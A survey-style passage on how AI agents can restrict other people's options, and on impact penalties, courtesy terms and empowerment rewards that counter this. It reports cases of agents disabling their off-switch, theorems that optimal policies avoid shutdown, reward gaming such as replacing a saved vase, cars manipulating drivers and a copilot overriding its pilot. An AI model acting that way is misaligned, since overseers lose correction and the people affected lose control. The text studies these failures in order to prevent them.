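Private rewards create a different problem, in which an agent doesn't bother to find out something its partner needs to know. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a text game where each agent must choose from a list with one hidden unsafe option, which only the other agent can reveal. To reveal it, the other agent must pay a fee of 0.10 and give up the chance to earn 0.35 on a question of its own. In one version, team success is worth 1 point in total, so revealing the unsafe option benefits the team, but the agent that reveals it gains only if its share of that point is above 0.45.

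Malenfant varied the fee and the share. GPT-5.6 Sol never looked up the danger when its share was just below the break-even point, and always did when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the same boundary less strictly, and looked it up in 46.3 per cent of all cases where doing so was against its own interest. Fable 5 did so in 97.9 per cent of such cases. There is an incentive to leave a partner uninformed, but these models didn't all follow it.

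In another experiment, a program rewrote the instructions for Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the game's overall score. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of cases in which agents looked up the danger fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game, where the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe. While that pattern held, agents no longer needed a partner's warning and did no worse without it. When Malenfant changed the pattern in two ways, success fell to 12.5 per cent under one change and to zero under the other. A second training method, CREDIT, replays each case with and without the lookup and rewards the difference the lookup made. Agents trained with CREDIT kept informing each other under all three patterns, though the smaller models still made poor use of the warnings.

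### Habits from playing with copies

Many team agents learn through self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the players, so the policy never trains with a partner that has different habits. This does little harm in a competitive game, because an opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps the agent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, show the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it relies on the human to help it get 8 points but gets 1.

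The test used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, and serve the soup for 20 points. One kitchen, Coordination Ring, is a loop that the cooks have to go round in compatible directions. The self-play agents usually expected one direction for each part of the task, while people had no such preference. The agents kept colliding with people "until the human gives way". A person who can go round either way has two options, or 1 bit. With a partner that never yields, only one option is left, which is 0 bits.

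Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculative, but they also ran a study with 60 people, each of whom played five kitchens with one type of agent. An agent trained with a simple imitation of human players scored significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01). The advantage was smaller than in simulation, which the researchers suggest was because real people adapt. In a cramped kitchen, for example, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same path, and people could learn to keep out of its way. The team's score then recovers because the person has given up a choice, but the score doesn't fully reflect that loss. Training with imitated humans didn't remove the problem entirely, since that agent still kept to the shorter path when it was carrying a plate.

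Later researchers trained agents with a population of self-play partners. This exposes the agents to more habits, but only habits that score well. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. None of the training partners makes tomato soup, so when a person who dislikes onions starts one, the agent spoils the plan. The paper proposes adding training partners with preferences that the game's reward doesn't favour.

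By 2023, agents could match people on the usual measure in at least one kitchen. In the user study of *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), participants played Coordination Ring with an agent trained on deliberately different conventions and scored higher than the average of 3.25 with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). No other agent in the study did this. *CooT* (2025) trains an agent to adjust to a new partner during play. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens in training. Its agent outscored earlier ones across the five original kitchens when paired with unfamiliar agents and with imitations of human players. The researchers also had 73 people play with six kinds of agent in two of the kitchens.

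These newer agents work better with strangers, but they are still judged mainly by how much soup the team serves. Participants in the *CooT* study were told to serve as many orders as they could. A player following that instruction would have no reason to insist on tomato soup or a slower route, so the score can't show whether the agent would have let them. The 2026 study also asked people about their experience with each agent, but their answers may not reflect the options the agent left them.

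### Planning around a person's reaction

An agent can also model people well and still restrict them. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue that self-driving cars that only try to stay out of everyone's way drive defensively and are hard for others to read. Their planner therefore accounts for how the car's actions affect human drivers. For each possible plan, it predicts the response that would be best for the driver, then picks the plan that gives the car the highest reward given that response.

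In an invented example, a self-driving car is about to change into Ben's lane. The car gains 5 points for merging ahead of him and 2 for merging behind. Ben loses 4 points if he brakes, and each of them loses 100 in a crash. If the car's planner assumes that Ben will hold his speed, merging ahead means a crash, so the car merges behind. If the planner predicts his reaction instead, it finds that he will brake to avoid the larger loss. The car merges ahead, Ben brakes, and their combined gain is 1 point instead of 2. The planner uses Ben's losses to predict what he will do, but the car's reward doesn't include them unless the designer adds a courtesy term.

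The poster for *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* contrasts the same two manoeuvres. A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while one that models the driver's reaction predicts that the driver will brake and merges ahead. In other simulated cases, the car blocked two lanes to get drivers into a third. The optimization produced these tactics without anyone programming them. A user study suggested that the car could cause such reactions in real people too.

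Counting reachable states would not show Ben's loss, because he can still keep his speed and crash, so two outcomes remain reachable. Individual power would show the loss if crashing weren't on the list of goals, which is a good reason to use it for cases where a person gives way to avoid something worse.

Predicting how people will react can also help them. At an intersection, Sadigh and colleagues' car backed up slightly so that the human driver would go first. A later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the approach as a game in which one side leads and the other follows, with the stated aim of safer outcomes. How the method affects the driver depends on the car's reward.

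In Overcooked, the agent trained with imitated humans who never adapted, so it couldn't learn to take advantage of people who do. Carroll and colleagues suggest modelling humans who learn during play. An agent trained with such a model could accommodate people better, but it could also learn to keep walking until they get out of its way.

### Rewards for influencing a partner

Some researchers reward influence directly. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus to an agent's reward whenever its action changes what other agents do. For one partner, with a base-2 logarithm, the bonus is

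the sum over the partner's actions b of p(b | a) × log2( p(b | a) / p(b) )

Here a is the agent's action, p(b | a) is the probability that the partner then does b, and p(b) is that probability averaged over the actions the agent might have taken. On average, the bonus equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so it resembles empowerment, with the partner's actions in place of future states.

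The formula gives the same bonus for informing a partner as for steering one. Suppose Ben goes left half the time and right half the time, depending on what the cart does. The cart might flash a light to show which room has the tool he needs, and he goes there. Or it might block one of the two corridors, and he takes the other. Either way, the cart's action determines his direction, so the bonus is 1 bit. But Ben can still go the other way after the flash, which leaves him 1 bit of options, while a blocked corridor leaves him 0 bits. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator has to check what the partner could have done as well as what the partner did.

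Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in two games where agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and in Harvest, they run out if everyone picks too many. Groups with the bonus collected more than groups without it. In one high-scoring Cleanup group, the agent with the bonus moved only when it was going after an apple, so a nearby agent could learn from its movement that there was an apple out of view. Here the agent influenced its neighbor by informing it, but the researchers acknowledge that an agent could also influence others in uncooperative ways.

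They see messages as a safer way to influence others than actions. In a second experiment, agents earned the bonus for sending symbols that changed what listeners did. A listener could ignore the symbols, and its own actions were trained only on the apples it collected, so it would keep responding only to messages that helped it. In Cleanup, the messages worked best when the speaker's message policy received no reward for apples. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to collect more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

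The correlations fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a good choice of settings could raise both influence and the number of apples collected. Jaques and colleagues point out that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker who misled others would lose their attention. They add that one-off encounters might not offer this protection. The argument also doesn't account for threats. Suppose the cart signals "move or I'll block the door" and does block the door when Ben stays. The message is accurate and Ben is better off responding. He is free to ignore it, but the cart controls what happens to him if he does.

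### What the power-seeking theorems prove

A more general worry is that capable agents will take options from others whatever their own reward is, because power helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a precise version of part of this claim. It defines the power of a state as the best average reward an agent could obtain from there on, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random rewards is higher on average than a single one.

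Their theorems compare actions that leave different ranges of options open. Suppose an agent can go left, into a room where it must stay for good, or right, where it can settle in any of three rooms. In 18 of the 24 ways of assigning rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the rooms, the best room is on the right, so an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward should go right in three quarters of the cases. The general result holds for any starting reward function. If one set of final outcomes contains a copy of another, and some technical conditions are met, at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour the larger set as the smaller one. Since being shut down is usually a single final state, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

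This result covers optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Trained policies are rarely optimal, and designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a further step in the wider argument. Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, the agent won't necessarily pursue it, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one.

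The theorems also don't show that anyone else loses options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Suppose the cart can move to a junction where it can reach 8 places instead of 2. If the junction is wide, Ben can still walk through and loses nothing. If only one of them fits, he might drop from 8 places to 2. The cart gains 2 bits in both cases, so its own power can't reveal which case it is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the same point in general terms, noting that power "is not inherently rivalrous". Seeking power means taking it from others only where both need something that one of them can use up or occupy. (Agents can still restrict people without gaining anything, as with the box that the assistant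 pushed into the hallway.)

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in the forum series *Instrumental convergence*, extended Turner and colleagues' definition to several agents and tested it in a few simulated environments. Their *Summary of the sequence* reports that agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete over states useful for reaching those goals, unless the experimenters actively aligned the goals. Harris limits this conclusion to the settings they studied. The results suggest that two agents can get in each other's way even when their goals are unrelated, but they don't show how common such competition would be in a workshop with two doors and room to pass.

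## Penalising an agent for restricting others

The cart keeps blocking the doorway because its reward doesn't depend on whether Ben can get out. A designer can change that with an impact penalty, which lowers the reward when the agent reduces what can still be done:

reward = task reward − λ × loss

The designer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one unit of loss.

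### What different penalties make the cart do

Suppose the task reward is Ana's options in bits, and the loss is how many fewer bits Ben has than he would if the cart were parked away from the door. Parking in the doorway then scores 7 − 3λ, parking beside the door scores 4 − λ, and parking in the distant spot scores 2 whatever λ is.

| λ | In the doorway | Beside the door | Away from the door | Where the cart parks |
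|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 | 2 | In the doorway |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | In the doorway |
| 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2 | Beside the door |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | Away from the door |

The doorway and the spot beside it tie when 7 − 3λ = 4 − λ, which gives λ = 1.5. The spot beside the door and the distant spot tie when 4 − λ = 2, which gives λ = 2. So the cart parks in the doorway when λ is below 1.5, beside the door when λ is between 1.5 and 2, and at the distant spot when λ is above 2.

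At λ = 1, a bit lost by Ben counts the same as a bit gained by Ana, and the cart still shuts him in because choosing the doorway over the place beside it gains 3 bits for Ana and takes only 2 from Ben. The compromise also appears only in a narrow range of λ. A designer who tried only λ = 1 and λ = 3 would see the cart trap Ben at the first value and be little use to Ana at the second, and might conclude that no compromise exists.

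### A hard limit instead of a penalty

The designer could instead limit how many bits the cart may take from Ben. With a limit below 1 bit, the cart stays away. With a limit from 1 bit up to just under 3, it parks beside the door, and with 3 or more it takes the doorway.

A limit protects Ben however much Ana stands to gain. If new tools raised her score in the doorway from 7 to 12 bits, a cart with λ = 1.75 would go back to blocking the door, because 12 − 5.25 = 6.75, which is more than 2.25. A cart with a 2-bit limit would stay where it was. A limit can also produce compromises that no value of λ can. Suppose parking beside the door cost Ben 2 bits instead of 1, so that it scored 4 − 2λ. It would beat the distant spot only when λ was below 1, and the doorway only when λ was above 3, so a penalised cart would never park there. A cart with a 2-bit limit would.

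On the other hand, the cart is not penalised for any loss within the limit. If parking beside the door gave Ana 2.1 bits instead of 4, a cart with a 2-bit limit would still park there, taking one bit from Ben to gain Ana 0.1. Limits can also be too rigid. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a robot asked to make an omelette. If the robot must never do anything irreversible, it can't break the eggs, however much people want the omelette. A penalty of the right size would let it break the eggs but deter it from breaking a vase to save a few seconds.

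The designer must also decide whether the limit applies at every moment or on average. If Ben may lose 2 bits on average, Ana's best plan is to spend half the time in the doorway and half beside it. This gives her 5.5 bits on average but leaves Ben shut in half the time. A 2-bit limit at every moment rules this plan out.

### How penalties for side effects developed

The first general penalties were for damaging the environment. Some early methods rewarded an agent for staying able to return to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues objected that this treats all irreversible actions alike. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't return to the start, so it loses no further reward by breaking another ninety-nine.

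Their alternative was relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, meaning the expected value of γ^N when the agent takes the best route and arrives after N steps. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and one that the agent can never reach has 0. The penalty is

the average, over all states y, of max(0, R(baseline; y) − R(current state; y))

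The baseline is the state against which the agent's current state is compared, and it serves the same purpose in training as the reference policy does in measurement. In one gridworld, an agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck, or to a place where it could still be moved. Both pushes are irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side of the box, but pushing it into the corner makes many more states unreachable. The agent pushed the box into the corner under the older penalty, but kept it movable under relative reachability.

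Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with rewards that the agent could still earn. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most that the agent could earn in future after taking action a in state s. The agent's reward becomes

task reward − λ × (the sum of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|) / (the sum of Q_i(s, nothing))

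where "nothing" is the action of standing still. The division keeps the penalty at a similar size whatever the scale of the extra rewards. The extra reward functions can be random. In their gridworlds, five random ones were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that none of them described, which suggests that keeping some abilities tends to preserve others as well.

Two years after the first paper, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave a reason for such penalties. Side effects matter, on this account, because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The agent therefore earns a bonus for the tasks it could still do:

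bonus = β × D × the average, over possible future tasks, of the expected value of γ^N

Here N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete the future task, and β has the same role as λ. D is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that. A second version replaces N with the larger of N and N′, where N′ is the number of steps needed from the baseline state, so the agent gets no credit for making a task easier than it would have been anyway.

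In a deterministic environment, this second version creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The relative reachability penalty for one task is max(0, γ^N′ − γ^N), which equals γ^N′ − min(γ^N′, γ^N). The min term is the bonus, and γ^N′ doesn't depend on what the agent does, so lowering the penalty raises the bonus by the same amount.

Krakovna and colleagues also tried a neural-network approximation because the exact calculation ran out of memory in their largest puzzle, which had three boxes and three coins. An agent with no bonus caused three side effects per attempt there, and the approximation reduced this to about one.

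### Whose abilities these penalties protect

All three methods calculate what the agent itself could still do. Suppose the cart parks in the doorway and its penalty is relative reachability without discounting. The cart can drive away at any time, so it can still reach every state it could reach before, and the penalty is zero even though Ben has only 2 of 16 outcomes left. With discounting, the cart receives a small penalty for being further from some places, but the amount depends on the cart's travel time, not Ben's.

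If the cart broke the lock so that the door could never open again, it would be penalised, because it could no longer reach a state with Ben in the corridor. These methods therefore protect people from permanent damage only because the damage also limits the agent. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent removed a pacing human from the grid by bumping into him. Their penalty made it walk around him, but the calculation treated him much like the crate in another gridworld, as part of the environment that some reward function might depend on.

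One obvious repair, penalising a fall in Ben's own bits as in the cart example, can miss some of his losses. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss some side effects, because empowerment may stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. For example, if the cart closed off eight rooms that Ben used and opened eight that he didn't, he would lose 0 bits. Relative reachability adds up the losses state by state, so if the designer calculated it from Ben's abilities, the cart would still be penalised for the eight rooms he lost.

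### How the baseline changes behaviour

A penalty also needs a baseline, and a badly chosen one can teach the agent a bad habit.

| Baseline | What the agent's effect is measured against | Habit it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent started | Stopping other people from changing things |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own useful work |
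| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leaving delayed harm to happen |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touched the plate. Agents with either relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change. Similarly, if Ben lends his tools to a colleague, he could have fewer options than he had that morning, and a cart penalised for the difference has a reason to stop him.

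The inaction baseline removes this incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi, and Ben would have lent his tools, without the agent. But it causes trouble when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so every step with an intact vase counted as a deviation. The agent therefore collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

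In one example, a pallet is about to slide across Ben's door, and the cart earns 10 points for moving it. Ben has 4 bits after the cart moves the pallet, but would have had 1 if the cart had never acted. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, the cart loses 3λ points at every step until it pushes the pallet back. Counting only losses prevents this here. It wasn't enough in the vase example when the penalty used discounting, because the agent was also penalised for states that had only become further away.

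Stepwise inaction, which Turner and colleagues introduced and a revision of the relative reachability paper adopted, penalises each action once, when the agent takes it. The agent is therefore penalised once for saving the vase and afterwards has no reason to put it back. With this baseline and a penalty on changes in both directions, attainable utility preservation passed all five of their gridworld tests, while an ordinary learning agent passed two. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass with the same two choices, so the improvement may come more from those choices than from using random reward functions.

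However, a single penalty can be far too small for a restriction that lasts. Suppose the cart starts away from the door, parks in the doorway at the first of 50 steps and stays there. Ana has her extra bits at every step, but the cart incurs the 3λ penalty only when it parks. After that, doing nothing means staying in the doorway, so staying incurs no penalty. Without discounting, the two thresholds rise from 1.5 and 2 to 75 and 100. The designer could fix this by penalising the cart for the whole predicted loss when it parks.

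Looking ahead in this way also helps with delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and when it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. The usual remedy is to simulate and compare two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start.

Even this can fail. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulated future. It can't avoid this penalty, because it has to open the door to get out. Once it is outside, its actions are compared with doing nothing, which would also let the vase break, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty. Krakovna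 and colleagues therefore recommend the ordinary inaction baseline, which keeps penalising the agent for a broken vase and so gives it a reason to close the door.

That recommendation brings back the problem with the belt, because the inaction baseline rewards an agent for undoing its own effects, whether by closing the door or by putting the vase back on the belt. The 2020 experiments didn't include the belt with the vase, but given the equivalence with relative reachability, the agent would probably have put the vase back. The baseline did help in the restaurant test, where the agent using the approximate method interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per attempt without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

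Both kinds of inaction baseline also assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a car on a winding road will crash if the agent driving it does nothing. The agent would therefore not be penalised for spilling coffee over the seats, because its behaviour is compared with a crash.

### Doing nothing at all

If λ is too high, the agent won't finish its task. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode. The agent could then earn none of the extra rewards, so the penalty, divided by its scale, was λ. Finishing the task was therefore worth 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

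Penalising gains as well as losses makes an agent more passive. Turner and colleagues did it to stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. In one test, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, because staying on left it able to do more than being shut down would. Penalising changes in both directions prevented this. But a cart penalised for any change in Ben's options would also be penalised for opening a door for him, so this isn't a good choice where the aim is to protect someone else's options, and it would be better to protect the off-switch separately.

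Researchers have chosen λ in different ways, and this affects how much their results show. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values and kept the one that performed best on a measure that included the side effects. A designer who doesn't know the side effects in advance couldn't do this. In 2020, they used the highest value at which the agent could still complete its task, which doesn't require knowing the side effects.

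It's better to start with a high λ and lower it. In the cart example, a designer who starts at λ = 3 will see the cart move from the distant spot to the place beside the door at λ = 2, and can stop there. If the designer starts at zero instead, the cart will first serve Ana very well from the doorway, and the designer may see no reason to raise λ.

A newer approach adjusts λ while the agent is running. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation in this way and gives guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This would help Ben only if somebody had counted his being shut in as an undesirable outcome.

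### Putting other people's prospects into the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, changed whose future the agent considers. In their basic setting, one agent finishes its work before others use the same place. At each step it receives its own reward multiplied by α1. When it finishes, it also receives

γ × α2 × the sum, over possible value functions V, of P(V) × V(final state)

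A value function V gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onwards, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The value functions may belong to several people, or to one person whose aims are uncertain. The paper calls α1 and α2 caring coefficients. When α2 = 0, the agent is indifferent to everyone else.

This formula also rewards active help. To discourage harm without rewarding help, the designer can replace V(final state) with the smaller of V(final state) and V(starting state). In one example, the agent plays with a doll and then leaves it for other agents to use. With the basic formula, it leaves the doll near most of them. When it maximises the value for whoever would be worst off, it puts the doll where the furthest user has the shortest walk. With the version that only discourages harm, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one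 user worse off.

The main experiment takes place in a workshop where two agents each need wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. In the version where both act at once, the first agent learns and the second follows a fixed plan. An agent loses one point for every step and another 100 if it can't finish.

| Weight on the second agent (α2) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
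|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The two thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and spares the second a loss of 90, so it is worthwhile once α2 exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting loses the first agent another 8 points and gives the second 8, so it is worthwhile only when the second agent counts for more than the first. A tiny weight is enough to make the first agent return the key because keeping it did great damage for almost no benefit, like the assistant pushing a box into the hallway.

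Value functions measure how well things turn out for people, so a blocked door lowers Ben's value only if the cart allows that he might want to leave. Suppose the cart treats all the goals on a list as equally likely and uses Ben's chance of attaining each one as V. The added term is then proportional to the sum inside individual power with ζ = 1. But the term has no logarithm, so it would penalise the cart as much for removing 14 of Ana's 128 outcomes as for removing 14 of Ben's 16.

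An appendix to *Be Considerate* comes closer to measuring the options other people have, because the agent's bonus depends on the share of their skills that they could still begin to use. In the test, five people might later need the key to a mail room, and the agent had to leave the key in one of three places. With the bonus's weight, α2, set to 1, the agent chose the nearest place, which only two of the five could enter. With α2 = 5, it chose a room open to four of them, and with α2 = 25 it walked to the common area, which all five could use. Including the fifth person was then worth 25 × 1/5 = 5 steps to the agent, compared with 1 step when α2 was 5.

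The method requires a lot of information about the other agents. In most of their experiments, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues trained the other agents first and gave the considerate agent the resulting value functions. For the mail room, they specified which rooms each person could enter. They acknowledge that they don't address how to obtain realistic value functions, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. An agent can also try to avoid the final penalty by never finishing. The researchers prove that this won't happen when there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy always reaches an end. It could happen if each step has a positive reward.

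Consideration for one person can also restrict another. In a further example, a gardener loses 20 points whenever someone walks across his garden. When the agent weighted his loss ten times as heavily as everyone else's, it paid 50 points to build a fence, and a third agent then had to take a longer route. (How to weigh several people against one another is a separate problem.)

### Courtesy between drivers

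The self-driving car that merges ahead of Ben because it predicts he will brake has the same gap in its reward. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, filled it with a courtesy term. The car minimises its own cost plus λ times

max(0, the driver's cost − the driver's cost in an alternative situation)

In the earlier example, merging ahead is now worth 5 − 4λ to the car, and merging behind is still worth 2. The car therefore merges behind Ben when λ is above 0.75. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, a more courteous car left a larger gap when it merged, and merged behind a driver who was going fast enough. At an intersection, it waited for an oncoming driver before turning left.

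The alternative situation is again a baseline, and they tested three. In the first, the car isn't on the road. In the second, it does whatever is best for the human driver, and in the third it carries on as before. In one test, the driver wanted to turn right at an intersection while the car approached from the left. With either of the first two baselines, the car slowed down and let the driver go first. With the third, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the car incurred no penalty for going first and did so. A designer can therefore call a car courteous without changing its behaviour much, by choosing a baseline in which it was already in the driver's way.

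In another simulation, an obstacle forced the car to use the oncoming lane, where a human driver was approaching. The car's courtesy term covered only that driver. When the term had a high enough weight, the car backed up to block a third vehicle behind it until the human had passed. Sun and colleagues treat this as helpful behaviour where humans have priority over other autonomous agents. If a person had been in the third vehicle, the car would have restricted that person as a courtesy to the oncoming driver.

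They also checked whether human drivers behave as if they had such a term. They fitted one cost function with courtesy and one without to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway, then used each to predict another 53. The version with courtesy came closer to what the drivers had done. This suggests that drivers consider each other, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a courteous car. It also doesn't settle the right value of λ, because a designer may want a car to be more considerate than the average driver.

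A later version, in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020), compares the other driver's likely behaviour with and without the car. The car's reward is highest when its presence doesn't change the driver's behaviour. This doesn't require an estimate of how much the driver would mind being influenced, but it discourages even helpful influence. A cart with this reward would avoid flashing its light to show Ben where his tool was, because he would change direction in response.

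### Penalties when several agents act

In almost all of these tests, only one agent learned. Researchers have recently begun to apply penalties where several agents make decisions. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) penalised language-model agents for favours that harmed an absent team. The share of favours that were harmful fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, while the share of tasks with any favour fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

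*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest penalty that keeps harm in a network of agents below a chosen target, but the formula doesn't follow from the bound used to prove it. The bound is a fraction with the penalty in the denominator. Solving for the penalty gives a sum of two terms, only one of which grows as the target gets stricter. The printed formula divides both terms by the target, so for a target below 1 it gives a larger penalty than the bound requires. That penalty would still keep harm below the target but could make the agents more passive than necessary.

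## Rewarding an agent for what its partner can do

A penalty can stop the cart from blocking Ben's door, but it gives the cart no reason to open the door for him. Some researchers have instead rewarded an assistant for increasing what its partner can do. The assistant doesn't try to find out what the partner wants, because if Ana, for example, can get to every tool in the workshop, she can get to the one she needs.

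### A bonus for the user's empowerment

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, short for "Assistance via Empowerment", give the assistant this reward:

reward = general reward + c × the user's empowerment

The general reward covers anything that doesn't depend on the user's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the user's empowerment counts. The paper illustrates the idea with a robot that controls four doors. The user wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer the goal might open door B instead. Door A is too small for the user, and door D leads to the same place as C, so a robot that maximises the user's empowerment opens B and C. The user can then reach the goal without the robot having to infer it.

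Du and colleagues compared this method with goal inference in a small gridworld. A simulated user heads straight for a goal cell, but only the assistant can move the blocks in the way. The goal-inference assistant updates a probability for each candidate goal after each of the user's moves. The AvE assistant simulates 1,000 random runs, counts the distinct end states and takes the logarithm of that count. The table gives the results of 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded the user in the middle of the grid.

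| Assistant | Candidate goals | User reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | Two, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference | Two, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference | Every cell | 50% | 2.27 |
| AvE | None needed | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the user's goal. The user then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither moved again. AvE avoids this because a block next to the user reduces the number of cells the user can reach. But with a short and correct list of goals, goal inference also always succeeded, and it took little more than half as many steps as AvE.

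### Variance as a cheap substitute

Du and colleagues also wanted to train an assistant while a person was playing a video game, but computing empowerment takes too long for that. They replaced it with the variance of the end positions in 10 simulated runs of random actions. In the gridworld, the user still reached the goal in at least 99 per cent of trials with this substitute, but needed more steps.

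Variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are, not on how many there are. If Ben is equally likely to end up at either end of a 10-metre corridor, the variance of his position is 25. If he is equally likely to end up at any of 11 evenly spaced points along it, the variance falls to 10, although his options have grown from 1 bit to 3.46 bits. An assistant rewarded for variance could therefore increase its reward by closing off the middle of the corridor.

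Random disturbances cause another problem. Du and colleagues note that the substitute assumes noise is equal everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. Suppose a pilot's actions contribute 4 to the variance of a spacecraft's end position in calm air, and chance contributes 1. In gusty air, the actions contribute 1 and chance contributes 9. Total variance doubles from 5 to 10, so an assistant trained on variance would favor gusty air. But for normally distributed noise, the information that the actions carry about the end position is ½ log2(1 + signal/noise), which falls from 1.16 bits to 0.08.

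### Landing a spacecraft with a copilot

The video game was Lunar Lander, in which a player uses three thrusters to land a small spacecraft between two flags. A copilot received the player's commands and could override them. Its input included the player's last 20 commands but not the location of the flags. Its reward still depended on landing in the right place, so the experiment tested adding an empowerment bonus to an ordinary assistant, not using empowerment alone.

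Du and colleagues first tried the copilots with simulated pilots. The bonus raised the rate of successful landings from 8.5 to 30.7 per cent for a pilot that chose the wrong action 30 per cent of the time, but made almost no difference for one that kept repeating its previous action. Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot. They landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the one trained with the bonus, a statistically significant difference.

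The bonus made the spacecraft slower and more stable, which most players could use to their advantage. But their comments suggested that they also had less control over the left and right thrusters. Because the player and the copilot share one spacecraft, the bonus measures what the spacecraft could do, whoever is steering it. A copilot can therefore increase the bonus while taking control away from the player. When the researchers set c too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, probably because a spacecraft can reach more places from the air than after it has landed.

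### Learning a partner's choices by watching

AvE needs a simulator in which the assistant can try out its partner's actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn by watching its partner, the leader. They rewarded the helper for the number or the entropy of the states the leader could reach, both calculated as if the helper stayed where it was, so that it couldn't raise its reward just by moving around.

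They tested this in two small grids. In one, the leader can get an apple only if the helper stands on a switch that keeps a door open. In the other, the door is always open and the apple is at the end of a narrow hallway, so the helper only has to keep out of the way. With a long horizon and a high discount factor, the helper succeeded in both.

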